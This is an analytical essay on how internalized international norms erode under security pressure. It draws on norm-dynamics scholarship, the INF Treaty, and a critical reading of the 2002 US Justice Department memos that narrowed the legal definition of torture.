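# How security pressure weakens internalized norms: the torture ban, the INF Treaty and AI rules

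## What an internalized norm is

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states. Governments dispute many of these standards and keep others only when it suits them, but a few become so embedded in a country's law, official routines and sense of what is thinkable that officials follow them without weighing each time whether to comply. Scholars call these norms internalized. In 2001 the ban on torture looked internalized in the United States, yet within a year of the September attacks the US government had approved interrogation methods that the ban appeared to forbid. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of missiles, also looked settled for a long time, but it ended in 2019. These failures are of practical interest now because governments and companies are writing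 rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while they race to build it.

### Norms, laws, habits and bargains

Scholars of international relations broadly agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, add that a norm has a quality of "oughtness". People who break one meet disapproval and usually try to explain themselves, and those explanations are good evidence that the norm exists. In the 1990s, while a campaign against land mines was spreading, the United States kept using them in South Korea and gave reasons why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it would have had nothing to explain if it had not recognized the norm. They treat the strength of a norm as separate from the behaviour of states, because a norm inferred from behaviour cannot then be used to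 explain that behaviour. Calling something a norm also does not imply approval of it, since slaveholders' belief that slavery was proper was a norm too.

Norms and legal rules only partly overlap. Harold Koh's *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999) gives an example of each without the other. States ratified a treaty against using land mines on civilians years before a real norm against the practice took hold. Americans widely accepted the norm against genocide long before the United States wrote it into domestic law in 1988.

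A habit is regular behaviour that nobody feels obliged to continue, so dropping it brings no blame. The difference between a habit and a norm can be unclear in customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do. *Why Do Nations Obey Custom* describes a loop in which a shared belief that a rule is binding produces regular behaviour, which in turn strengthens the belief.

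In a bargain, each side keeps its promise because it wants the other side to do the same. Koh objects that theories that explain all international law this way leave the decision to comply "perpetually calculated", as if a driver worked out at every red light whether stopping was worthwhile.

Koh places these relationships between rules and conduct on a scale, which he illustrates with driving. One person might drive on the left in England by coincidence. Another conforms, following the rule when it is convenient. A third complies, to avoid a ticket or a crash. Koh uses the word "obedience" only for people who have made the rule part of their own values. By this definition, a driver who slows from 100 miles an hour to 60 on seeing a police car only complies with the speed limit.

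### How states internalize norms

In Koh's account, a state moves up that scale through its domestic institutions. Someone, often a campaigner or a private lawyer, provokes an interaction with a government or its officials in a forum that can declare the law, such as a court or a treaty body. The forum then has to interpret the norm for the case at hand. The state internalizes the norm if that interpretation enters its own law and procedures.

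The torture ban is one of Koh's American examples. In 1980, in *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala*, a US appeals court allowed Paraguayan victims to sue a Paraguayan official for torture under an eighteenth-century statute. Other courts followed, and supporters of the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1992 cited those rulings as precedents. Koh argues that the Act helped bring sceptical officials in George H. W. Bush's administration to accept ratification of the United Nations convention against torture.

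He distinguishes three forms of internalization, which can come in any order. Social internalization happens when a norm gains so much public legitimacy that most people follow it. Political internalization happens when elites accept the norm and press for it as government policy. Legal internalization happens when executive action, legislation or a court ruling makes the norm part of domestic law.

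Much of legal internalization happens through routine, as one of Koh's cases shows. In November 1992 the US Coast Guard stopped a boat of fleeing Haitians ten miles off Florida. American policy was to send back Haitians caught on the high seas, and the Coast Guard began planning to do so. But a presidential proclamation had already extended US waters from three miles to twelve. After a Justice Department official learned of a 1988 opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch, the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore. The officials involved did not need to sympathize with the refugees. But when officials follow a rule because government lawyers tell them it applies, the rule will loosen if the lawyers change their reading.

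Something close to that happened in the wider Haitian case, which Koh litigated. The United States had ratified the Refugee Convention, and Congress had passed a statute against returning refugees to their persecutors. When Haitians began to flee by sea in 1991, the government argued that the duty did not apply outside US territory, and the Supreme Court agreed. The policy changed only in 1994, after pressure from the Congressional Black Caucus and others. Koh, who concedes that his process works "sporadically", counts this as eventual movement towards compliance. It is at least as good an example of a new interpretation overriding an existing statutory rule for about three years.

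Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm across the international system. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new norm. Once roughly a third of states have done so, a cascade tends to follow, in which other governments adopt the norm because they want legitimacy, esteem or conformity with their peers. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to 1930, to spread to twenty states; some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years, even where there was no domestic pressure. In the third stage, internalization, conformity becomes "almost automatic". Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether armies should spare medical staff. Finnemore and Sikkink credit much of this to repetition and to professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers what to value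 as well as what to do.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model ends with internalization. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) adds a fourth stage, regression, and applies the revised model to the torture ban. García Iommi argues that internalized norms remain open to dispute and that scholars should stop assuming automatic compliance. On her definition, a norm is internalized when the people it concerns accept it as valid formally, socially and culturally. This is probably closer to how torture was debated after 2001, but a definition that covers only validity can't be used to predict what a government will do. Finnemore and Sikkink's stronger definition can, although the prediction may turn out to be wrong.

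### The signs, and what each is worth

Nobody can directly observe what officials find unthinkable, so the evidence has to come from outward signs. A domestic statute is the easiest sign to check, but it shows only that a legislature accepted the norm when it passed the law, and its wording may be narrower than the treaty it implements. Training goes deeper because it shapes what recruits regard as normal work. Bureaucratic routines also go deeper, since a Coast Guard officer with a standing procedure does not reopen the legal question at sea. But the superiors who write manuals and procedures can also rewrite them, sometimes quickly and out of public view.

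A community shows what it thinks when it condemns breaches, though condemning other people's breaches is easy. A government that denies or hides its own breach usually knows what others will think of it. Silence is hard to interpret because, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, a fully internalized norm provokes no reaction when nobody considers breaking it, and from outside that can look much like indifference.

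The most informative sign that a government has internalized a norm is that it complies even when doing so requires a sacrifice, but this sign is also the hardest to find. When compliance requires no sacrifice, a government that has internalized the norm behaves the same as one that complies only out of self-interest.

### The torture ban in law

The central treaty is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). Under article 1, torture has four elements:

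- severe pain or suffering, physical or mental;
- intent to inflict it;
- a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or any reason based on discrimination;
- the involvement of a public official, who inflicts the pain, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

Under the UN Convention against Torture, pain that arises only from lawful sanctions does not count as torture. Article 2(2) bars states from invoking war, the threat of war, political instability or any other emergency to justify torture.

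Article 16 of the UN Convention against Torture requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. It expressly extends to such treatment only the duties in articles 10 to 13, which concern training, the review of interrogation rules, investigation and complaints. It does not extend the article 4 duty to make the conduct a crime, and article 2(2), which rules out war or any other emergency as a justification, mentions only torture. A government that could classify a method under article 16 rather than as torture could therefore argue from the text that the strictest rules did not apply.

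The torture ban is very widely accepted on paper. The United Nations treaty record lists 176 parties to the Convention against Torture, most recently Saint Lucia, which joined in February 2026. When President Ronald Reagan sent the Convention to the Senate in May 1988, he told senators that the United States had taken an active part in negotiating it (Reagan Library, 1988).

The United States ratified the Convention against Torture in October 1994, with conditions. One reservation, in the record of declarations headed *United States of America*, limits the duty under article 16 to treatment that the Fifth, Eighth or Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution already prohibit. The United States also declared that the Convention was not self-executing, so Congress had to pass legislation to implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Convention Against Torture (CAT)*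 (2006).

Congress had done so that April, in the chapter of the U.S. Code headed *Torture*. The penalty is up to twenty years in prison, or death or a life sentence if the victim dies. The offence covers only acts committed outside the United States and leaves conduct at home to other criminal law. In one respect the definition is broader than article 1, since prosecutors need not show any particular purpose. In others it is tighter. The offender must have "specifically intended" severe pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only as "prolonged mental harm", and only if it results from one of four listed causes:

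- severe physical pain, inflicted or threatened;
- mind-altering substances, or other procedures meant to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly, used or threatened;
- a threat of imminent death;
- a threat to do any of these things to someone else.

Each of these phrases left later lawyers room for interpretation. In August 2002, the Justice Department's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* limited the definition of torture to acts "of an extreme nature".

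Several human rights treaties allow states to derogate from certain duties in an emergency, that is, to declare a temporary suspension of them. States cannot suspend a non-derogable duty in any emergency. The Committee against Torture, the ten experts who monitor the Convention, calls the prohibition of torture both absolute and non-derogable in its second General Comment, which the Atlas of Torture database reproduces.

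Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as summarized in Orakhelashvili's *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, permits no derogation. This means that states cannot contract out of it, and any agreement that departs from it is invalid. Two states may agree to waive an ordinary trade rule between themselves, but they cannot validly agree to let each other torture. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, annexed a list of norms it had earlier treated as peremptory to its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* reprints the list of eight, which includes the prohibitions of torture, genocide, slavery and aggression. Peremptory status limits what states may lawfully agree to but does not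 make them obey, and states have continued to invade one another despite the prohibition of aggression.

### A prohibition and a bargain

The INF Treaty was a reciprocal commitment. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it obliged their two countries to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China had not signed the treaty and had no obligations under it. Each party gave up its missiles because the other did, so if one cheated, leaving was a normal response for the other. The torture ban, by contrast, binds a state even if its enemies torture prisoners. The INF Treaty was probably never fully internalized. Law and routine supported it, but there is less sign that officials in either country thought such missiles wrong in themselves. Koh himself lists arms control among the fields where state-centred theories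 based on calculation still largely hold.

Most of the evidence for internalization comes from settings where compliance required little sacrifice, such as Koh's example of seat belts, or women's suffrage. Even the American record on torture before 2001, as he tells it, consists largely of lawsuits against foreign officials, which did not put US security at risk. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right about the third stage, officials facing a grave threat should not seriously consider the forbidden act, and higher stakes should change little. If governments were calculating all along, they should comply only while it requires little sacrifice. The question is whether internalization still predicts behaviour when security is at stake. An intermediate possibility is that a norm fails to prevent the act but still shapes how officials go about it, so that they redefine the rule or conceal the breach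 where a purely calculating government would not bother.

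## How settled norms weaken, and how weakening is measured

McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007), written while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was still running its interrogation programme, tries to explain how the United States turned against the torture ban it had helped to write. In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, campaigners persuade governments to adopt a norm. McKeown reverses this process, with senior officials, whom he calls norm revisionists, campaigning against an established norm. He argues that members of the Bush administration presented torture as a necessary tool in the "War on Terror", and that Americans came to accept it as a useful weapon against their enemies. His 2009 article on the same argument compares these tactics with the campaign against land mines, which had turned a military question into a humanitarian one, and finds that the officials did the reverse with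 torture.

On this account, a security shock weakens a norm by making the revisionists believable. The decline starts inside a leading state and may then spread. McKeown thought that most of the world still accepted the torture ban, but that further torture by liberal states could cause a legitimacy crisis for the international norm too. He also believed that any public challenge weakens a norm somewhat, even when its defenders win the argument.

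Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, was not convinced by McKeown's evidence. He relied heavily on the American public's apathy, but she thought other governments' reactions were a better gauge, since the ban is a standard among states. She also pointed out that a government that tortures may ruin its own moral authority without weakening the norm. But she took seriously one implication of McKeown's theory, that openly claiming a rule does not apply harms the norm more than breaking the rule and denying it. If so, activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terror suspects were taking a risk, because the administration might have responded by openly claiming the right to kill them.

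### When dispute weakens a norm

Other scholars, among them Antje Wiener, hold nearly the opposite view, that people from different legal and political traditions come to accept a rule as legitimate partly by arguing over what it means. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) objected that neither camp could say when a dispute strengthens a norm and when it weakens one. They argue that it depends on what the parties are disputing.

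In applicatory contestation, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In validity contestation, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann called "justificatory" in 2013, someone denies that the norm should bind at all. Two officials who disagree about whether a certain length of sleep deprivation amounts to torture are disputing how the ban applies. An official who says a government may torture when enough lives are at stake is attacking the ban's validity, because the ban allows no exceptions.

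Treaty drafters cannot foresee every case, so disputes about how a norm applies are routine, and they often end with a more specific rule. A dispute about whether the norm is valid challenges the shared sense of obligation. If enough governments stop feeling obliged, breaches become common and other governments stop calling them breaches. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann say a norm is eroded at that point. They think this is most likely when the argument moves from application to validity and when it never settles.

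Deitelhoff and Zimmermann discuss two cases, the responsibility to protect and the ban on commercial whaling. The responsibility to protect, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 2005, obliges each state to protect its people from genocide, ethnic cleansing, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and obliges other states to step in if it massively fails. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, tried to invoke it after a cyclone struck Myanmar and the ruling junta refused foreign help. Other governments turned him down, which made it clear that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. In the second case, the International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade, partly because the United States threatened sanctions, no country was whaling commercially. Opponents later moved from disputing how the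 ban applied to disputing whether there should be one, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider this a serious problem for the norm.

The responsibility to protect is a rather easy case. Hardly any government would say publicly that it may massacre its own people, so an attack on the norm's validity was never very likely. Russia and China had rejected a Security Council resolution on Syria that did not even mention the norm explicitly, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also treated the dispute over Syria as a problem of application. A norm could pass their test for a long time while protecting very few people. They concede that constant non-compliance eventually destroys a norm, whatever governments say about it.

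The fullest test of the theory is the book *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023). It compares four contemporary norms: the torture ban, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, and the duty to prosecute grave international crimes, which the International Criminal Court (ICC) puts into practice. It also examines two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, for comparison. The norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims. They stayed robust when challengers disputed how the norms should be applied, provided the dispute did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers turned to attacking validity because they perceived that international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

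The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the clearest example of unfairness weakening a norm. In 2008 its prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. According to *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024), the African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case, as the Court's statute allows, arguing that it was undermining peace efforts in Darfur. The Council noted the request but took no action. African states then proposed letting the General Assembly defer cases if the Council did not act, but the proposal did not win a majority. Complaints about particular cases gave way to claims that the Court was a colonial instrument. Al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment. The African Union eventually called on its members to withdraw from the Court, and Burundi did so in 2017.

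The situation is different when a security shock hits a powerful country, such as the United States in 2001, which had plenty of influence over international institutions. Lesch and colleagues note that powerful states may attack a norm's validity from the start because they worry less about shaming and sanctions. The historical finding about power is therefore probably the better guide here.

A more awkward problem is that governments under pressure do not always argue in the open. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, describe the American case as "covert validity contestation". In public, the Bush administration insisted that the United States did not torture, so the dispute looked applicatory, and earlier research had classified it that way. Internally, its lawyers argued that the president could override domestic and international law and authorize torture, which contradicts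 the ban's absolute character. Before the memos came out in 2004, anyone applying the theory to the public statements alone would have called the dispute harmless. The distinction still seems good, but in a security crisis the evidence needed to draw it may arrive years late.

### Power, precision and a changed environment

A different group of explanations gives less weight to what challengers argue than to who they are and what kind of rule they face. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, start from breaches. When a state breaks a norm and nobody punishes it, others follow, and the norm erodes. Their examples include the norm against using mercenaries and the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare. In a later article with six case studies, Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, set out the conditions more fully:

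- Challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders are likely to get a change.
- If the norm is precise and its wider environment is changing, nobody can stretch the wording to fit the new situation, and the norm dies.
- If the norm is vague and its environment is stable, governments reinterpret it so that it covers less, and it survives.

They add that governments tend to challenge a norm by negotiation if it belongs to an international regime or organization, and otherwise by breaking it. The American challenge to the torture ban fits this pattern poorly. The ban has its own treaty and monitoring committee, but the United States challenged it mainly through secret practices and secret legal opinions.

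Panke and Petersohn's theory predicts whether a norm will survive a security shock once one has decided whether the shock changed the norm's environment. That is hard to decide without knowing the outcome. The September 11 attacks changed American security policy at once, but the human rights law around the torture ban stayed much the same. The theory predicts that the ban would die if security policy counts as its environment, and survive if human rights law does.

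In *How Norms Die*, Fazal and Gunitsky distinguish between norms that decline slowly and norms that decline quickly. Slow decline happens when small infractions at the edges of a norm accumulate because nobody defends it firmly. Their example is Russia's annexation of Crimea, in which Russia took one region instead of all of Ukraine and justified itself by appealing to other norms, such as self-determination. Quick decline follows an upheaval among the great powers. Colonialism was accepted for centuries and became intolerable shortly after the Second World War, when neither superpower would defend it. By this reasoning, a terrorist attack, which doesn't change how the great powers rank, should matter less than a change in which state is strongest or in what the strongest state wants.

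These theories differ most directly over precision. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect a precise rule to provoke fewer disputes about its application, and a prohibition to provoke fewer than a duty to act. Schmidt and Sikkink likewise list precision among the reasons to expect the torture ban to be resilient. Panke and Petersohn, by contrast, argue that precision makes a norm brittle when the world around it changes.

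Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Panke and Petersohn count a vague rule as surviving even if it has shrunk until it no longer restrains a powerful state or protects the people it once covered. Precision may affect how a norm fails more than whether it fails. The INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned by their range, and a government that wants a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can do little to reinterpret those numbers, so it has to cheat or leave. Precise wording does not always prevent reinterpretation, however. The detailed definition in the American torture statute gave lawyers more phrases to reinterpret. A number seems to protect a rule from redefinition much better than a long definition does.

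### Whether norms die at all

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They find that each became obsolete, changed or was replaced rather than dying. They argue that a norm belongs to a larger structure of related rules, which supports it when governments break it. A norm can therefore recover even from a high level of non-compliance, sometimes in modified form and after a long time.

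García Iommi reaches a similar position while working within the life-cycle model. She holds that internalized norms stay open to dispute, and that disputes about how to apply a norm help to internalize it, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink stress habit. In her view, the American debate after 2001 does not prove that the torture ban was never internalized in the United States. Like Percy and Sandholtz, she says that a norm may become obsolete, change or be replaced, but she calls these outcomes forms of regression, while Percy and Sandholtz say that they happen instead of death. To that extent, the disagreement is about terminology. Percy and Sandholtz define dying as ceasing "to exist in any form", a definition that few norms with a long history could ever meet.

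They forecast that compliance will fall after a security shock and then recover. The historical record they draw on makes this plausible, and the forecast usefully corrects McKeown, who was writing during the events. But it reveals little about the period that matters most in a crisis, before compliance recovers. A prisoner under interrogation in 2002 gained nothing from the prospect that the norm would later regain its strength. García Iommi's account does not forecast conduct.

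### Five ways a rule can give way

The theories mainly concern whether a norm ends up weaker. How a government gets round the norm also matters, and an invented example makes the differences easier to see. Three countries share a lake and sign a treaty that keeps armed vessels off it. Any party may withdraw after six months' notice. All three comply for forty years, and their naval academies teach cadets that the lake is closed. Then raiders cross the water by night and kill villagers in one of the countries.

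| How the rule gives way | What that country's government does | What it tells its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | Sends patrol boats with their guns stowed below deck | A vessel is armed only while its guns are mounted |
| Secret violation | Hides machine guns on the night ferries | It has no armed vessels on the lake |
| Open override | Sends gunboats the next morning | The treaty forbids this, but the raids leave no choice |
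| Lawful exit | Gives notice, waits six months, then sends gunboats | The treaty no longer binds it |
| Obsolescence | Buys shore missiles that cover the whole lake and scraps its gunboats | Nothing, since nobody asks |

In redefinition, a government disputes how the rule applies, and it can do this repeatedly, narrowing the rule a little each time. Secret violation leaves the public rule untouched and implicitly acknowledges it, since the government would have no reason to hide the breach if it thought its neighbours would not mind. In an open override, the government admits the breach and claims that necessity outweighs the rule, which challenges the rule's validity at least for as long as the emergency lasts. A government that withdraws lawfully also refuses to be bound, but it complies until the notice period ends, which gives its neighbours time to prepare. Temporary suspension, where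 a treaty permits it, is a milder form of lawful withdrawal. A rule can also become obsolete without any decision about it. For example, a lake can be as heavily armed as it would have been with the banned gunboats while every government still complies with the ban.

Governments combine these. After 2001, American government lawyers redefined torture in secret memos, which officials used to deny any violation. The order can also vary. A government that starts by violating a norm secretly may override it openly once a leak makes denial ineffective, or it may redefine the norm to permit what it has already done.

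### Measuring robustness

An observer counting armed vessels on the lake would detect a breach immediately only under open override. Under secret violation, the count would stay at zero until someone found the hidden weapons. Under redefinition, it would depend on whose definition of an armed vessel the observer used. After a lawful exit, the gunboats would be visible, but none would be in breach.

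Researchers no longer rely on violations alone to measure a norm's robustness. Zimmermann and Deitelhoff's *Norms under Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of studies that judge robustness on four dimensions, and Schmidt and Sikkink applied those dimensions to the torture ban.

- **Concordance** is the belief that a norm, and the institutions that monitor it, are legitimate. Schmidt and Sikkink look at how many states ratify the treaties against torture, whether any withdraw, and how many opt out of particular clauses.
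- **Third-party reactions** are what other states do, in words or materially, when somebody breaks the norm. Schmidt and Sikkink began with 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, which record complaints that foreign officials made in private. Silence or applause would suggest a weaker norm.
- **Compliance** is how far conduct matches the norm. They use the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which scores torture in each of 202 countries from 0 to 2 for every year from 1981 to 2011.
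- **Implementation** is the adoption of the norm into laws and institutions. Schmidt and Sikkink insist on including enforcement, so they look at prosecutions and court rulings as well as at new monitoring bodies.

Compliance alone is not enough to measure a norm's strength. The worldwide average torture score got worse mainly between 1981 and 1990, when the United States was not contesting the ban and governments were negotiating and then joining the Convention against Torture. The average hardly moved after 2000, when the United States, the most powerful state in the world, was contesting the ban. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the norm was collapsing in the 1980s and stable after 2000.

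CIRI's coders work from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, so a country can look worse because investigators have become better at finding abuse, or stricter about what they call abuse. Averages also hide differences between countries. Schmidt and Sikkink found an effect only after separating the forty states that actively helped the CIA from the rest, and the helpers did worse. And a breach means different things depending on how others respond to it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest that an American violation of the torture ban might even strengthen the ban if other states condemned the violation.

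A researcher who looked only at treaties and speeches would conclude that the torture ban was strong, yet Amnesty International counted 141 countries practising torture in 2014. Ratifying a human rights treaty demands little of a government, and governments rarely bother to leave one they are ignoring. Reservations and enforcement are better evidence because they demand more. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, observe that scholars who start from different concepts of robustness often reach competing conclusions, and the argument over torture seems to be an example. McKeown studied the ban's legitimacy inside the United States and concluded that it was slowly dying. He could be right even if Schmidt and Sikkink, who studied the whole world, are also right that the ban was damaged in some places and met with resistance to its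 erosion in others.

The four dimensions also change at different speeds. Ratifications change over years, and court cases take a decade or more. Other governments cannot react to a breach they have not heard about, and even the leaked cables include nothing classified as top secret. A norm therefore tends to look stronger during a security crisis than it is. One partial remedy is to rate the norm's strength before the crisis and then see whether the rating predicts restraint, as Jeffrey Legro did with the rules of warfare in place before the Second World War.

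## Redefinition: how US government lawyers narrowed the torture ban

In early 2001, the torture ban looked strong in the United States, which had ratified the Convention against Torture and made torture abroad a federal crime. But no prosecutor had yet brought charges under the statute, so no court had interpreted its main terms in a criminal case. After the September 11 attacks, executive branch lawyers supplied their own definitions, which left the treaty and the statute in place but narrowed what each prohibited.

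### The Geneva Conventions

The lawyers began with the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which govern the treatment of people captured in war. Common Article 3, which appears in all four, bans torture, cruel treatment and degrading treatment in any armed conflict "not of an international character". On 7 February 2002, in the White House's *Humane Treatment of Taliban and al Qaeda Detainees* (2002), President George W. Bush accepted the Justice Department's view that the Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda, because al Qaeda was not a state and could not be a party to them. He also accepted that Common Article 3 did not apply, because the conflict was international in scope.

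This argument gave "international" two meanings. In the main body of the Conventions it meant "between states", and in Common Article 3 it meant "across borders". Under this reading, neither part protected al Qaeda prisoners. Bush decided that the Conventions did apply to the conflict with the Taliban, who had ruled Afghanistan, but that Taliban prisoners were unlawful combatants rather than prisoners of war and that Common Article 3 did not protect them either.

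Bush still promised humane treatment as a matter of policy. The promise covered the armed forces but not the CIA, and it required the forces to follow the principles of the Conventions only as far as was "appropriate and consistent with military necessity". The public heard a simpler version. *Geneva Convention Applies to Taliban, not Al Qaeda* (2002), a Defense Department story, reported the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, as saying that the United States would go on treating all detainees humanely and by the standards of the Conventions.

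The decision also affected who might be prosecuted, because the War Crimes Act, a US statute, made breaches of Common Article 3 crimes. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, had written in a draft memo that January that the new kind of war made the Conventions' limits on questioning prisoners "obsolete" (quoted in Birdsall, 2016, *But we don't call it 'torture'!*). In the same draft, he listed a lower risk of prosecution among the advantages of setting the Conventions aside.

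### What counts as severe pain

With the Geneva Conventions set aside, the torture statute was the main legal obstacle to harsh interrogation. On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department sent Gonzales what is now the best known of the "torture memos". Jay Bybee, the head of the OLC, signed it, and his deputy John Yoo drafted most of it.

The statute forbids acts specifically intended to cause severe pain or suffering, but it does not define "severe". The lawyers first consulted dictionaries, which gave a broad definition of severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. They then found the words "severe pain" in federal statutes about health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency as symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead an ordinary person to expect serious danger to health, serious impairment of bodily functions or serious dysfunction of an organ without prompt treatment.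 From this the lawyers concluded that pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

This is a bad inference. In the health statutes, severe pain is a symptom that might reasonably send someone to hospital, but the lawyers used the statutes to set a minimum level of pain for torture. A person with a tooth abscess can be in severe pain without being near organ failure. The lawyers also made the statutes' list of harms more drastic, replacing serious jeopardy to health with death and serious dysfunction of an organ with organ failure. They required only pain as intense as that accompanying such injuries, not the injuries themselves, but an interrogator cannot tell when a prisoner's pain has reached that level.

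The lawyers also made a historical argument. In 1988 the Reagan administration proposed to ratify the Convention on the understanding that torture meant "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics complained that this raised the threshold for torture, and George H. W. Bush's administration replaced the phrase with "severe". The lawyers in 2002 acknowledged the change and called it rhetorical. They cited Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser in 1990, who had told the Senate that the Reagan administration had intended no higher standard than the Convention's. If Sofaer was right, the Reagan phrase should be read to mean only "severe" in its ordinary sense. The lawyers instead took "severe" to mean "excruciating and agonizing".

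The two foreign cases the lawyers used are decent evidence that courts distinguish torture from lesser cruelty, but they are even odder support for a narrow definition because both governments lost. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that five British techniques, including hooding, wall-standing and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the country's security service had no authority to shake suspects or tie them in painful positions, and did not expressly decide whether the methods were torture. The lawyers took both decisions as permission for "an aggressive interpretation" of "torture".

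For mental pain, the statute requires "prolonged mental harm". The lawyers took this to mean harm lasting months or even years, and gave post-traumatic stress disorder as an example, though the statute sets no such period. In practice, this reading mattered more than the phrase about organ failure, as the advice on waterboarding shows.

### Intent

The statute also requires specific intent, which in American criminal law means aiming for the forbidden result. In the August memo, the Justice Department took this to mean that severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective". On this view, an interrogator who knew for certain that a method would cause severe pain would not be guilty of torture if the pain was not his objective.

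The lawyers conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from such knowledge, but explained how an interrogator could rebut the inference. An honest belief that no prolonged mental harm would follow was a complete defence, in theory even if the belief was unreasonable. The interrogator could show his honesty by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts or looking at past experience. The lawyers also cited a Supreme Court footnote suggesting that good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice might count, so a memo from their own office could supply part of the defence.

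The lawyers' argument about intent has more textual support than their argument about pain, because the United States attached the words "specifically intended" to its ratification. It still fits badly with the Convention. Article 1 lists obtaining information first among the purposes that make inflicting severe pain torture, so the drafters plainly had interrogators in mind. An interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk wants the pain, because he is relying on it to get the information. A court that honestly applied the lawyers' own distinction between acting because of a result and acting in spite of it would convict him. When the department replaced the memo in 2004, it said that a motive such as protecting national security has no bearing on whether someone had specific intent.

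### Presidential power and the defences

After narrowing the definition of torture, the lawyers argued that the statute did not apply to interrogations under the president's war powers, whatever the interrogators did. They claimed that because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy combatants than it could direct troops on a battlefield. American courts prefer to read a statute so that it doesn't conflict with the Constitution, if the wording reasonably allows it, so the lawyers read an exemption into the statute. They added that even if Congress had meant to cover wartime interrogations, the Justice Department could not prosecute officials carrying out the president's orders.

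A court can avoid a constitutional conflict in this way only if the statute's words allow another meaning. Congress wrote the torture statute specifically for officials acting abroad, and a version that exempts wartime interrogators leaves out the American officials most likely to break it. The Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules about captures and the armed forces, which the lawyers did not discuss in this part of the memo. They also did not mention *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the case American lawyers normally start with when a president and Congress conflict. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Birdsall quotes Koh, by then dean of Yale Law School, calling the memo "perhaps the most clearly legally erroneous opinion I have ever read".

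If the memo's argument about presidential power were sound, the president could have ordered acts that everyone agreed were torture, so the definition of torture would not have mattered. Schmidt and Sikkink had this argument in mind when they called the American challenge a covert attack on the ban's validity.

Finally, the lawyers offered two defences in case their other arguments failed. Necessity, also called the "choice of evils", excuses a person who breaks the criminal law to prevent a greater harm. The lawyers thought an interrogator could plead it because a prisoner might know of another attack on the scale of September 11. As in the ticking-bomb argument, they weighed the harm to the prisoner against the harm the attack would cause. The defence would be stronger the more certain officials were that the prisoner had the information, and the more likely and deadly the attack was. If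 a court rejected necessity, the interrogator might be able to rely on self-defence instead.

The lawyers acknowledged that the necessity defence is not available where the legislature has already weighed the two evils, but said that Congress had not done so here. Article 2(2) of the Convention rules out any emergency as a justification for torture, but Congress had not copied it into the statute. When advising American interrogators, the lawyers treated that omission as deliberate, yet earlier in the same memo they had relied on article 2(2) to interpret an Israeli judgment. They argued that the Israeli court had not regarded the methods before it as torture, because it had left room for a necessity defence, which article 2(2) would have forbidden if the methods were torture.

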